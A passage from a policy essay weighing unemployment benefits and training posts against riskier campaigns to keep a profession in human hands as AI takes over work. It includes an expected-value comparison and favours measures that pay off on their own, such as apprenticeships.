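A more basic objection is that the search for small interventions with large effects is a distraction, because most workers threatened by AI need income and training, which governments already know how to provide. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed a law that, after a sharp rise in unemployment, would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). The law would help workers whether or not there is a tipping point in how people delegate work to AI.

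Suppose a budget could either keep 1,000 people in training posts for ten years with certainty or fund a campaign to tip a whole profession towards human work. The campaign would keep 10,000 people in work for ten years if it succeeded and none if it failed, so it is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Nobody has measured the tipping point for a profession, so nobody can say whether that chance is 30 per cent or 1 per cent. An official responsible for those 1,000 people has good reason to choose the training posts.

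Steady support also has limits. Unemployment benefits replace income but don't give people decisions to make. If AI keeps getting cheaper, keeping people in their roles through subsidies alone will cost more and more. A government that never looks for small interventions with large effects may spend more each year while preserving fewer roles.

Choosing measures that are worth their cost even if they don't set off wider change can reduce the conflict. Apprenticeships train people whether or not the profession reaches a tipping point, and callers benefit from reaching someone who can correct a mistake even if private companies don't copy the arrangement. Public disclosure of automation is weaker by this standard, because most of its value depends on how other people react.
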